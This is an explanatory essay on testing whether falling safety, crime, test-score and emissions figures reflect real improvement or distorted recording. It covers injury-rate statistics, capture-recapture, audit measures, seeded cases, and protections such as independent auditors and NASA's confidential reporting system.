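*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) uses similar calculations to argue against comparing companies by their total recordable incident rate (TRIR). In one example, a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, and another with 24 injuries in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible true rates, is 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. These ranges overlap so much that a client can't be confident the second company is safer. A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000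 people, to justify quoting a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place.

They also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies and concluded that the rate is 96–98% random, meaning that their best model correctly predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials. The figure does not measure how much of the difference between companies is due to luck.

The reported size of their dataset, 3.26 trillion hours, is almost certainly wrong. Ten companies would have needed about 109 million full-time workers throughout the 15 years to reach that total, more than the 106 million private-sector workers OSHA protected in 2012. This makes the analysis of company records harder to trust, although the confidence intervals don't depend on the total.

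### Whether fewer injuries mean fewer deaths

Many safety managers have assumed that preventing minor injuries also prevents deaths. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, popularised this idea in the 1930s. He argued that minor and serious accidents have the same causes and occur in roughly fixed proportions.

Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998) found that years with more recorded accidents tended to have fewer deaths in Finland's construction industry between 1977 and 1991, with a correlation of about −0.82.

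This suggests that a national accident rate can be a poor guide to whether fewer people are dying. It doesn't show that minor accidents save lives, or that sites with fewer accidents are more dangerous. The study compared national figures over only 15 years, and any two series that drift in opposite directions will show a strong negative correlation. The same correlation would appear if deaths were falling while employers got better at recording minor accidents.

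Deaths in American construction stayed just above 1,000 a year from 2017 to 2020, while the industry's official injury rate fell from 3.1 to 2.5, according to ENR's *Is the Obsession With Recordable Injury Rates a Deadly Safety Distraction?* Hallowell and colleagues likewise found no association between injury rates and deaths in the records of ten companies, but deaths are so rare that a modest link would be hard to detect in a sample that small. The best reason to doubt Heinrich's idea is that many minor injuries, such as cut fingers, have little to do with the hazards that kill people, such as collapsing trenches.

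### The case for injury rates and zero-injury goals

Construction Management's *Have we been measuring safety all wrong?* argues that every proposed replacement for the recordable injury rate is less standardised, and that any replacement would need to be consistent enough for fair comparisons. Even Hallowell and colleagues accept that the rate can help compare whole industries over long periods. These are good reasons to keep collecting the figures, but they don't justify using one year's rate to choose between two small contractors.

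Some alternatives avoid the small-numbers problem. ASSP's *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), a podcast from the American Society of Safety Professionals, discusses assessments of whether sites have proper controls for high-energy hazards, such as heavy loads and live electricity. An inspector can check hundreds of these controls a year, whether or not anyone gets hurt. But if contracts come to depend on the results, companies will have a reason to choose lenient inspectors.

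Supporters of zero-injury goals argue that any other target means accepting some injuries in advance. The Confederation of Finnish Construction Industries says that zero accidents are possible and that companies must investigate every accident and dangerous situation. Deaths in Finnish construction fell from about 50 a year in the 1970s to seven in 2020, according to YIT's *Every accident is one too many*. But machinery, regulation and the size of the workforce also changed over those decades, so it is hard to say how much the goal contributed.

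Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty (2017) compared large British contractors and found that serious and fatal accidents were more common at those with zero-accident policies. But the difference was small, and the companies may have been doing different kinds of work, so the finding is not good evidence that the policies cause harm.

A zero goal is probably most harmful when people lose money or status for reporting the injury that ends a perfect record. The Finnish version, at least, depends on people reporting accidents, because nobody can investigate accidents they don't hear about. BP had a similar goal of "no accidents, no harm to people", but the Baker panel found that its managers and refinery workers didn't clearly understand what this required of them in process safety.

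## How to test whether a falling number is real

Some tests of whether a fall in a headline metric is real take an afternoon with existing figures, while others require new measurements, auditors or staged events. The quick tests are worth trying first because their results often show whether the others are worth doing.

### Compare a count people can hide with one they can't

Outsiders with no stake in the headline metric record deaths, hospital admissions and insurance claims, but the employer may be the only one to record a sprained wrist. If prevention caused the fall, both kinds of harm should usually have fallen by similar proportions. The comparison of homicides with other violent crime in Washington, D.C. used the same reasoning.

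Suppose minor injuries in an industry fall from 5,000 to 3,000 while deaths fall from 100 to 95. If deaths had also fallen by 40%, there would have been about 60, which is 35 fewer than the actual number. Chance alone gives this gap a standard deviation of about √(95 + 0.6² × 100), or 11. The gap is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and many of the missing minor injuries probably still happened.

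The same test is useless at a small scale. If deaths had fallen from 10 to 9, the gap would be only 3, less than one standard deviation. A single factory therefore has to count something more common than deaths, such as ambulance call-outs.

The test also misleads if the two kinds of harm have different causes, as minor injuries and deaths in construction often do. Faster ambulances can also reduce deaths even if accidents are as common as before. Comparing harms with similar causes, such as fatal and non-fatal falls from height, is safer.

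Governments run crime victim surveys, in which interviewers ask a random sample of people what crimes they have suffered and whether they told the police. Scaling up the answers gives the number of crimes that victims say they reported. Dividing the police count by that number gives the share that police recorded, which is c in the recording chain. An anonymous survey of workers can do much the same for injuries.

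The criminologist Tim Hope, in *The Effect of ‘Third Party’ Pressure on Police Crime Recording Practice*, made this calculation for crime in England and Wales between 1981 and 2003/04. By 1991 police were recording just under half of the robberies that victims said they had reported, and the share had been rising. It then fell over a period in which the government set targets for reducing robbery. Woundings and thefts from the person, such as bag-snatching, had no such targets, and police recorded a growing share of them. Hope infers that police may have played down the violence in some robberies and recorded them as thefts.

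His inference is plausible, but the second period began in 1991, eight years before the targets, so comparing whole periods can't show that recording changed when the targets began. New national recording rules in 1998 and 2002 also affected the figures, but they were meant to make recording more complete, so they don't easily explain why robbery recording moved in the opposite direction.

Hope also found a distortion that made the police look worse. Police recorded a smaller share of burglaries with losses while those burglaries were increasing in the 1980s, then almost all of them after burglary declined, which he attributes to workload. The recorded figures would have understated both the rise in burglary and the later fall.

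Victim surveys have gaps too. They can't count murders, and household surveys leave out crimes against businesses. Victims forget some incidents and report others that aren't legally crimes. These errors barely distort the trend if they stay about the same from year to year.

### Look for pile-ups and sudden jumps

A target with a cut-off gives people a reason to move cases across it. If an ambulance service has to reach patients within eight minutes, its true response times should still be spread smoothly around that mark, because nothing about roads or traffic changes at eight minutes.

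Suppose a service aims to reach 75% of calls within eight minutes and reports that it reached 1,500 of 2,000 in time, exactly meeting the target. Near the cut-off, each ten-second interval should contain about 50 calls. But the last interval before the cut-off contains 170, and the next four contain 20 each. That is 120 more calls than expected before the cut-off and 120 fewer after it (4 × 30). Moving those 120 calls back after the cut-off leaves 1,380 on time, or 69%.

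This test needs the individual times, not just the percentage that met the target. As with hospital waiting times, a spike just under the target doesn't show whether people worked faster or altered the records, but a second clock, such as the ambulance's tracker, can. Plotting times from before the target was introduced also helps, because people tend to round times to ten or thirty minutes, which can cause a spike even without a target.

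A smooth curve is weaker evidence that the times are accurate than a spike is that they are false. A clerk who spreads the false times over several minutes, or starts every clock late, won't leave a spike.

The date a target began is also worth checking. If robberies fall from 5,000 to 4,000 in the target's first year while thefts from the person rise from 10,000 to 11,000, the total hasn't changed, and the obvious suspicion is that some robberies were refiled as thefts. Adding neighbouring categories together takes little work, but it can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

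A number can also improve suddenly without anyone manipulating it. Officials often set targets after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Results from similar places without the target give some idea of how much better.

Replacing a test or a form can be even more revealing, because the switch does not immediately change the thing being measured. After 1986 a large American school district replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another. Third-grade maths scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next three years. Part of the drop arose because the new test compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. The rest was probably because teachers and pupils had got used to the old test.

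### Measure again where nothing depends on the result

To find out what the recovery meant, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991) gave 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools the district's old test, which it had not used for four years. The old test served as an audit measure, which is a second measurement of the same thing with no reward or penalty attached.

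The scores below are grade equivalents. A score of 4.2, for example, is typical of a pupil two months into fourth grade.

| Year | Test | Median maths score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, used by the district | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, used by the district | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, used by the district | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

By the district's own results, maths achievement was as high in 1990 as in 1986, but on the old test it had fallen by about four school months. After an adjustment for the age of the norms, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one.

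Pupils might have tried less hard when the result didn't matter. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave other pupils a parallel version of the new test, also with nothing at stake, and their scores differed from the official ones by no more than a month. Lack of effort therefore probably explains little of the gap, although recent practice on the official test could have hidden some of its effect.

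The reading results were less clear. Scores on the old test had also fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the case for inflated scores rests on rather little evidence, including this one experiment with unnamed tests in an unnamed district. The objection is reasonable, since outsiders can't check the experiment or repeat it in the same district. But the researchers had to grant anonymity to get access. Another district withdrew a few weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

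Public data from Texas support the same conclusion. Texas used its state test to judge pupils, teachers and schools. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils, with no consequences for them or their schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test they rose by only 0.13 to 0.15, much as they did in the rest of the country.

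Fourth-grade maths did improve. Over a slightly earlier period, scores on the national test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, well above the national trend, although the state test showed even larger gains. The gap between black and white pupils shrank quickly on the state test but widened slightly on the national one.

Klein and colleagues did not establish why the tests diverged. Two reading tests may cover different skills, so their scores needn't rise together. Pupils may also try less hard on the national test, but that would lower its scores every year and leave the trend much the same.

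An audit measure can also change in ways that make the result look better. Education Week (2008) quotes Koretz on Kentucky, where fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the national one. Kentucky's score on the national test then rose 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998. But Lauress Wise notes that the share of pupils excluded from the calculation had grown from 3.9% to 8.9%. Leaving out more pupils with disabilities or limited English could have raised the average by itself.

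Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the gain remained when a reanalysis used Kentucky's own reading test to estimate how the excluded pupils would have done. Checking who is in the sample each year is still a sensible precaution with any audit measure.

A well-known audit measure of this kind comes from car emissions testing. Regulators test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed driving cycle. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on roads in California. Two of the cars had emitted about half the legal limit of nitrogen oxides or less in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

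Ordinary driving could not by itself explain the first two cars' results. Driving on roads is more demanding than a laboratory test, so some difference was to be expected, but the engines were already warm, which normally means lower emissions than after a cold start. The third car also stayed at or below the limit on every kind of route except steep rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

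Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and limited their conclusions to the three cars. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), the two cars with high emissions were Volkswagens, and the US Environmental Protection Agency said the study had raised questions about them. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise a laboratory test. The emission controls worked fully only during the test.

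Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test any number of times without exposing the software. An audit measure works best when it differs from the official test in ways the organisation hasn't prepared for. It needn't be very expensive. Carder and colleagues (2016) report that the award for the road study was about $69,000.

### Reread a random sample

A re-audit takes more labour, because somebody who knows the rules has to read the records one by one. But it is the best test for refiling, and it gives an estimate of how many events are filed under the wrong heading.

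Suppose the headline count of serious events falls 11% in a year, from 9,000 to 8,000. There are also 20,000 records of lesser events. An auditor draws 400 of these at random and finds that 20, or 5%, should have been classed as serious. At that rate, about 1,000 serious events are missing from the headline count.

The sample might have been unlucky, so the estimate needs a margin of error. For a share p in a sample of n records, the 95% margin is

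1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.05 and n = 400, the margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points, or 430 records, so the number of missing events is between about 570 and 1,430.

The size of the fall also depends on how many events were missing the year before. If 400 were missing, the true count fell from 9,400 to 9,000, or about 4%.

| | Published serious events | Missing from lesser records | Corrected total |
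|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 9,000 | 400 | 9,400 |
| This year | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Change | −11% | | −4% |

Even the 4% is uncertain. If the auditor got the 400 by finding 8 misfiled records in a sample of the same size, the margin on the change between the two years is about 510 events, so the true change could be from a fall of about 910 to a rise of about 110. Halving that margin would take four times as many records in each year. An organisation that audits only the year it is worried about has no baseline, and may mistake a long-standing error rate for a new one.

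The auditor should also reread some of the records classified as serious. If 2% of the 8,000 belong in the lesser category, the corrected total falls by 160. The audit is more reliable if the auditor doesn't know how the original officer classified each case, and if somebody outside the organisation draws the sample.

A re-audit can't find events that never reached the files, and a record may leave out the fact that made an event serious. Phoning a random sample of the people involved can reveal some of these omissions. Starting earlier in the recording process is better still, as inspectors did for HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014) when they traced calls from the public.

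Checking whether police record the crimes reported to them requires reading the calls, not just comparing the total number of calls with the total number of crimes. In one English police area in 2000, Hope found that 18% of the incidents police attended were recorded as crimes, compared with about two in three for burglary and theft. Many of the other calls were not about crimes, so the low overall figure doesn't show that police ignored four-fifths of crime.

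Hope also argues that audits of individual decisions can miss systematic changes in recording. This is a fair criticism of one-off audits, but repeating the audit every year with the same sample design and rules would largely address it.

### Estimate the missing cases from two lists

Capture-recapture, a method biologists developed for counting wild animals, can estimate how many events went unrecorded. It requires two lists of the same kind of event, with enough detail to match individual cases between them.

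Suppose N injuries occur. One list contains n₁ of them, another contains n₂, and m injuries appear on both. The first list has caught a share n₁/N of all injuries. If the lists are independent, it should have caught the same share of the injuries on the second list, which is m/n₂. Therefore

m/n₂ = n₁/N, which gives N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If a company's injury log contains 400 cases, a clinic's records contain 500 and 200 appear in both, the estimated total is 400 × 500 / 200 = 1,000. Suppose the log falls to 240 cases the next year, the clinic still has 500 and the overlap is 120. The estimate is still 240 × 500 / 120 = 1,000. The log contains 40% fewer cases, but the number of injuries probably hasn't changed.

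Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, applied the method to records from 1998 to 2001 in six American states. One list came from an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics survey in which employers report injuries, and the other from claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured workers. Boden and Ozonoff matched cases by details such as name, employer and date of injury, and included only injuries serious enough to qualify for lost-time benefits.

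For Washington state, the survey accounted for 110,312 injuries and the compensation records for 200,254, with 104,664 in both. The formula gives a total of about 211,060, so the survey covered only 52% of the injuries, and about 5,160 were in neither source.

Across the six states, after adjustments for differences between workers and employers, the survey caught between 51% and 76% of injuries and the compensation records between 65% and 93%. Boden and Ozonoff estimated that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries in total. A state with good compensation records could have a poor survey, so the completeness of one list was not a reliable guide to the completeness of the other.

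These estimates assume that the lists are independent, which is unlikely. The same person may fill in the survey and handle compensation claims. Some employers wrongly believe they needn't report an injury in the survey if it doesn't qualify for compensation. An injury on one list is therefore more likely to be on the other, so the overlap m is too large and N is too small.

Boden and Ozonoff tested how much this could matter by assuming different odds ratios. An odds ratio of 5 means that the odds of an injury being in the compensation records are five times higher if it is also in the survey. If b injuries are only on the first list and c only on the second, then

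injuries on neither list = odds ratio × b × c / m

With an odds ratio of 1, meaning independence, this gives the same 5,160 for Washington state. With an odds ratio of 5, it gives about 25,800. Over the six states, assuming an odds ratio of 5 raised the estimated number of injuries missing from the survey to more than 610,000. The two lists alone can't show which odds ratio is right, but a third list can help.

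Errors in matching bias the result in the other direction. If a misspelt name hides a match, m is too small and N too large. Nestoriak and Pierce (2009) re-examined the undercount for the Bureau, which runs the survey, in *Comparing Workers’ Compensation claims with establishments’ responses to the SOII*. Boden later varied several of the assumptions in an analysis of Californian records, *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*. As long as he assumed independence, he estimated that the survey captured between 42% and 49% of injuries. Allowing for dependence changed the estimate most, and lowered it further.

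The research is strong evidence that the survey missed many injuries, but the exact number is much less certain. Capture-recapture also can't count injuries that have no chance of reaching either list, which is a more serious weakness when judging a trend.

Suppose there are 1,000 injuries, and 300 of the injured workers tell nobody. Of the other 700 injuries, one list records 60% and the other independently records 50%. The lists contain 420 and 350 cases, with 210 on both. The formula gives 420 × 350 / 210 = 700, which omits the 300 injuries that nobody reported. If a new bonus scheme silences another 100 injured workers, the estimate will fall to 600 and the scheme will look successful.

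At least one of the lists should therefore come from a source that doesn't depend on anyone telling the employer, such as hospital records or an anonymous survey.

### Plant known cases and see how many are counted

Seeded cases are test events that an auditor places among the real ones to see what share the monitoring catches. Airports use them when they send staff through security with dummy weapons. The auditor knows how many test events went in, so they can calculate the share caught without estimating how many real events occurred.

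For example, auditors might phone in 50 invented hazard reports to a company's safety line. If 30 of them appear in the monthly count, the company is counting about 60% of the reports it receives. A published count of 300 real reports would then suggest that the line received about 500. With only 50 invented reports, the true figure could be from about 410 to 650.

Suppose the company had published 450 reports the year before, when 45 out of 50 seeds reached the count. That also implies about 500 calls, so workers seem to have reported about as much in both years, even though the published number fell by a third.

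Seeding is the most expensive and intrusive of these tests. Somebody has to invent realistic cases, keep them from triggering a dangerous or wasteful response, and remove them from the published figures afterwards. Staff who recognise a seed may handle it with unusual care, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Seeds that are easier to classify than real cases also make the monitoring look better than it is.

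The result applies only to the steps in the recording chain after the seed. Invented phone calls can show whether clerks record what they hear, but not whether an injured worker would dare to call.

Sometimes a check finds nothing wrong at all. That doesn't mean the error rate is zero, and the rule of three gives a quick upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

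p ≈ 3/n

If auditors reread 100 random records and find no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. With 20,000 records, that allows for 600 misfiled events. A clean sample of 400 lowers the limit to 0.75%, or 150 events.

The rule assumes that the checks are random and that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who catches only half of them needs twice as many clean checks for the same limit. Ten clean checks are very weak evidence if the site chose which records to show.

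### Which test to use

The table matches common warning signs with the test most likely to explain them.

| Symptom | Test | Result that suggests distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm has fallen sharply | Compare it with deaths, hospital admissions or an anonymous survey | The count that is harder to hide has barely fallen |
| Many results are just inside a target | Plot individual results around the cut-off | There is a pile-up on the good side and a gap on the bad side |
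| The number improved as soon as a target began | Add neighbouring categories and compare with places that had no target | The combined total hasn't fallen |
| Scores keep rising on a test people can prepare for | Use an audit measure under different conditions | The gain is much smaller or absent |
| A less serious category is growing | Reread a random sample from both years | The share of misfiled records has risen |
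| The headline count is falling but another organisation's list isn't | Use capture-recapture in both years | The estimated total stays level |
| Monitoring finds almost nothing | Plant seeded cases | Many of the seeds never reach the count |
| An audit found no errors | Apply the rule of three | The upper limit is large enough to explain the fall |

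## How to protect a safety measurement

The tests above detect distortion after it has happened. An organisation can make distortion harder beforehand by deciding who records harm, who checks the records and what happens to people who speak up. In the earlier model of a manager who can either prevent events or hide them, these protections make hiding less attractive. They also cost money, and each protects only part of the recording chain.

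### Separate the people who measure from the people measured

Companies often choose and pay the auditors who check them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, an audit often sold for less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably never took them.

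Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, they assigned auditors randomly and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. An independent agency then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

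Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a plant below the legal limit. The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better people doesn't explain the improvement. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants received them all together.

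Independent checkers also need authority over the records. Washington's police had a review unit with that authority but disbanded it without a replacement. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General recommends giving a new unit written powers, enough trained staff, the right to return reports to officers, and a duty to tell managers regularly how many reports it rejects and why. A sudden fall in rejections would be worth investigating, since it could mean that officers have improved or that reviewers have stopped checking reports.

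This protection covers how events are recorded and classified. It can fail if someone who wants a low number controls the reviewers' budget, and it does nothing about unreported events.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

The best-known scheme for getting people to report comes from American aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an incident at United Airlines that October had foreshadowed the accident, but the warning stayed within the company.

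The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following year. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with FAA funding.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. They can phone the reporter for details and alert an airport, manufacturer or agency that can fix the hazard. NASA then sends back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, deletes other identifying details and destroys the original report. The reporter keeps the strip as proof of filing.

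The rules in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) protect reporters in two ways. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their certificate if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
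- It didn't involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to accident investigators, and sends both to the FAA, with the names still on them. These exceptions prevent people from using the scheme to escape responsibility for reckless flying or serious harm, but they also mean the scheme works best for near misses and smaller mistakes.

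NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023. Reports grew from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. This growth is good evidence that aviation workers trust the scheme, although it doesn't show how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

The counts of reports to NASA can't serve as safety rates. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Dividing by the number of flights would correct for the missing traffic but not for changes in people's willingness to report, which depends partly on the legal protection. AOPA's *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat*, written by a lawyer who advises pilots, recommends filing because a report can spare a pilot from punishment. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* points out that airlines' flight-data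 programmes may also affect which events crews report to NASA.

NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. The FAA advises against using them to measure trends but recommends them for finding hazards that need more study.

A random survey of pilots would be a better source of rates, because researchers know each person's chance of being chosen and can use it to estimate how common an event is among all pilots. The National Academies' *Sample Surveys* explains that ASRS can't provide statistically valid estimates because its reporters choose whether to report. NASA had tried such a survey, but in 2007 it at first refused to release the results, partly because it feared they could damage public confidence in airlines.

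Confidential reporting also needs enough staff. Some years ago, the director of ASRS told the news organisation InvestigateWest that the scheme's funding had been flat since 1997 and that it fully processed only 20% of reports. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so the scheme relies on airlines, airports and regulators to act on its alerts. The scheme would be harder to copy in a factory, because colleagues in a small team can often guess who wrote an anonymous report.

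### Reward reports and repairs

Employers can reward people for reporting hazards instead of for having few injuries. This protects reporting directly, but it creates new ways to cheat. Workers may report trivial hazards, split one hazard into three reports or invent near misses to meet a monthly quota.

Rewarding repairs is better because a repair is useful in itself, but the choice of measure still matters. Suppose one site fixes 40 of 50 reported hazards and another fixes 60 of 100. A bonus for the percentage fixed favours the first site, and the second could catch up by discouraging reports. A bonus for the number fixed favours the second site but encourages both to repair many loose signs before one faulty boiler.

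A manager may also mark hazards as fixed when they aren't. If an inspector revisits a random 20 of the 60 repairs marked as done and finds 5 unfinished, only about 45 of the 60 were finished. It is probably best to reward verified repairs of serious hazards, not the number of reports.

There is less evidence for these rewards than for independent auditing. A cheaper way to encourage reporting may be to tell people what happened after they reported something, since English hospitals that did so received more incident reports.

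### Pair metrics and weight them by severity

Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, advised managers in *High Output Management* (1983) to pair indicators so that the second measures the damage that pursuing the first might cause. A useful partner for a headline safety metric is a number that gets worse when people game the metric.

A company could pair recordable injuries with cases treated by first aid alone. If recordable injuries fall from 40 to 20 while first-aid cases rise from 200 to 220, the total is still 240, and somebody should check the first-aid records for misclassified injuries. Pairing takes little extra work because the company usually has both numbers already. But if both fall by half, the company can't tell from the pair whether it prevented injuries or people stopped reporting them. Pairing also fails if the same manager compiles both numbers and earns a bonus on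 both.

Weighting events by severity addresses another weakness of plain counts, which treat minor and serious events alike, but somebody has to choose the weights. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and two colleagues introduced in 2016, takes them from the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales. Each crime is weighted by the guidelines' starting point, in days of prison, for a single offender with no previous convictions. If the starting point is a fine, the weight is the number of days it would take to earn that amount at the minimum wage. Several British police forces have adopted the index.

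Severity weights also change which kinds of cheating pay. Suppose a robbery counts for 365 days and a theft for 2.

| | Robberies | Thefts | Plain count | Weighted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 38,500 |
| 10 robberies filed as thefts | 90 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 34,870 |
| 100 thefts left unrecorded | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 38,300 |

Hiding 100 thefts, which cuts the plain count by 9%, hardly affects the index. Misfiling ten robberies as lesser offences cuts the index by 9%, though the plain count stays the same. A police force that adopts the index should therefore concentrate its audits on the border between serious and lesser offences.

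The index is also volatile in small areas. If a murder counted for 15 years (5,475 days), one more murder would raise this district's index by 14%. And the weights are specific to one legal system. Police officers in Scotland have objected that the Cambridge index doesn't reflect Scottish sentencing.

### Make checks hard to anticipate

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to judge whether a county's air is clean enough. Many of the monitors for airborne particles have run only one day in six to save money, on dates the EPA published in advance.

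Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution on the other five days. Around these monitors, particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to breaking the limit. The gap disappeared where a monitor had been retired, and there was none around monitors that ran every day. On monitored days, local governments were also 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less.

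Choosing monitoring days at random would help. If a county has ten very polluted days a year and none falls on a scheduled monitoring day, none will be recorded. If each day instead had an independent one-in-six chance of being monitored, the chance of missing all ten would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. Random dates need no more readings than fixed ones, though staff have to be available at short notice. Daily monitoring would cover every polluted day, but by the EPA's 1993 estimates it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six.

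The problem continued after the period Zou studied. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when monitors on a one-in-three-day schedule were off. Reilly (2025), in *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*, reports the office's concern that the published schedule lets companies adjust their emissions.

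Pollution was also about 4% higher when daily monitors were offline, which a published calendar can't explain. Operators may have switched monitors off on bad days, or the conditions that cause heavy pollution may also have caused equipment to fail. States can typically miss up to 25% of a monitor's required readings each quarter, so either could have happened within that limit.

People have less reason to leave gaps in the data if the gaps count against them. Under the Acid Rain Program, which limited power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions, the EPA replaces missing readings with the recent maximum once too many are missing, a researcher told Resources, an environmental policy magazine. A company could likewise assume that any site that doesn't report its injury figures has repeated its worst recent month. This is harsh on sites whose computers really did fail, so it makes sense to allow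 a few gaps first.

Changing a measure can also keep people from preparing for it. An organisation might collect five indicators all year and draw one at random afterwards to decide the bonus. A trick that improves only one indicator then has a one-in-five chance of counting towards the bonus, while better maintenance that improves all five counts whichever is drawn. Announcing the choice beforehand would be worse, because managers could neglect the other four, as happened with overdue safety tasks at BP's refinery once they no longer affected bonuses.

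Replacing an indicator makes it hard to compare one year with the next. When the US government redesigned its crime victim survey, it ran the old and new versions together for 18 months, each with half the sample, according to the National Academies. If the old version had found 50 crimes per 1,000 people and the new one 70, analysts could have multiplied earlier results by 1.4 to compare them with later ones. Running two versions takes money and patience, but without an overlap nobody can tell whether a different result comes from a change in risk or from the new questions.

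### Protect statisticians and whistleblowers by law

Legal independence protects publication, the last step of the recording chain. Parliament created the UK Statistics Authority in 2007 to answer to Parliament, not ministers, which made it easier for the authority to withdraw its quality label from police figures in 2014. Argentina lacked such protection. In 2007 its government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and published inflation then fell far below independent estimates. The government later fined private economists who published their own figures, which closed a second feedback channel.

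An independent statistician still has to find out that something is wrong. Britain's statistics authority acted after James Patrick, a London police constable, spoke out. Laws in Britain and the United States forbid employers to punish many kinds of whistleblower, but the remedy usually comes after the whistleblower has been harmed. In March 2014 Patrick announced that he was resigning because of how the force had treated him.

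Several of the people who exposed distorted figures elsewhere had already left their jobs, including the doctor in Phoenix and the New York officers who answered Eterno and Silverman's surveys. An organisation that relies on whistleblowers will therefore tend to hear about problems late. Confidential reporting reaches people who are still at work. The organisation can also have an outsider conduct exit interviews, which cost little.

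### How much should depend on the number?

The historian Jerry Muller, in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), argues that organisations should attach fewer rewards and penalties to metrics. He thinks numbers are most useful when professionals use them to examine and improve their own work, and most harmful when distant managers use them to set pay or publish rankings. Campbell's law supports his advice because it predicts that an indicator will be corrupted less when less depends on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports it when important work is hard to measure.

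Defenders of targets reply that services can deteriorate if nobody is accountable for the results, and they can point to the fall in English waiting times. On this view, the remedy for a corrupted number is to check it.

A second part of the Gujarat experiment doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that this led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. They suggest that the threat of punishment was too remote from the inspection. These results were preliminary, but they are a reason to doubt that more information is enough when the people causing harm would prefer to ignore it.

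The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gets more information by promising not to punish the person who reports. The promise covers only that person, so the FAA can still make an airline or airport fix the hazard. The sensible rule is probably to attach consequences to what outsiders can measure for themselves and remove them from what only insiders can report.

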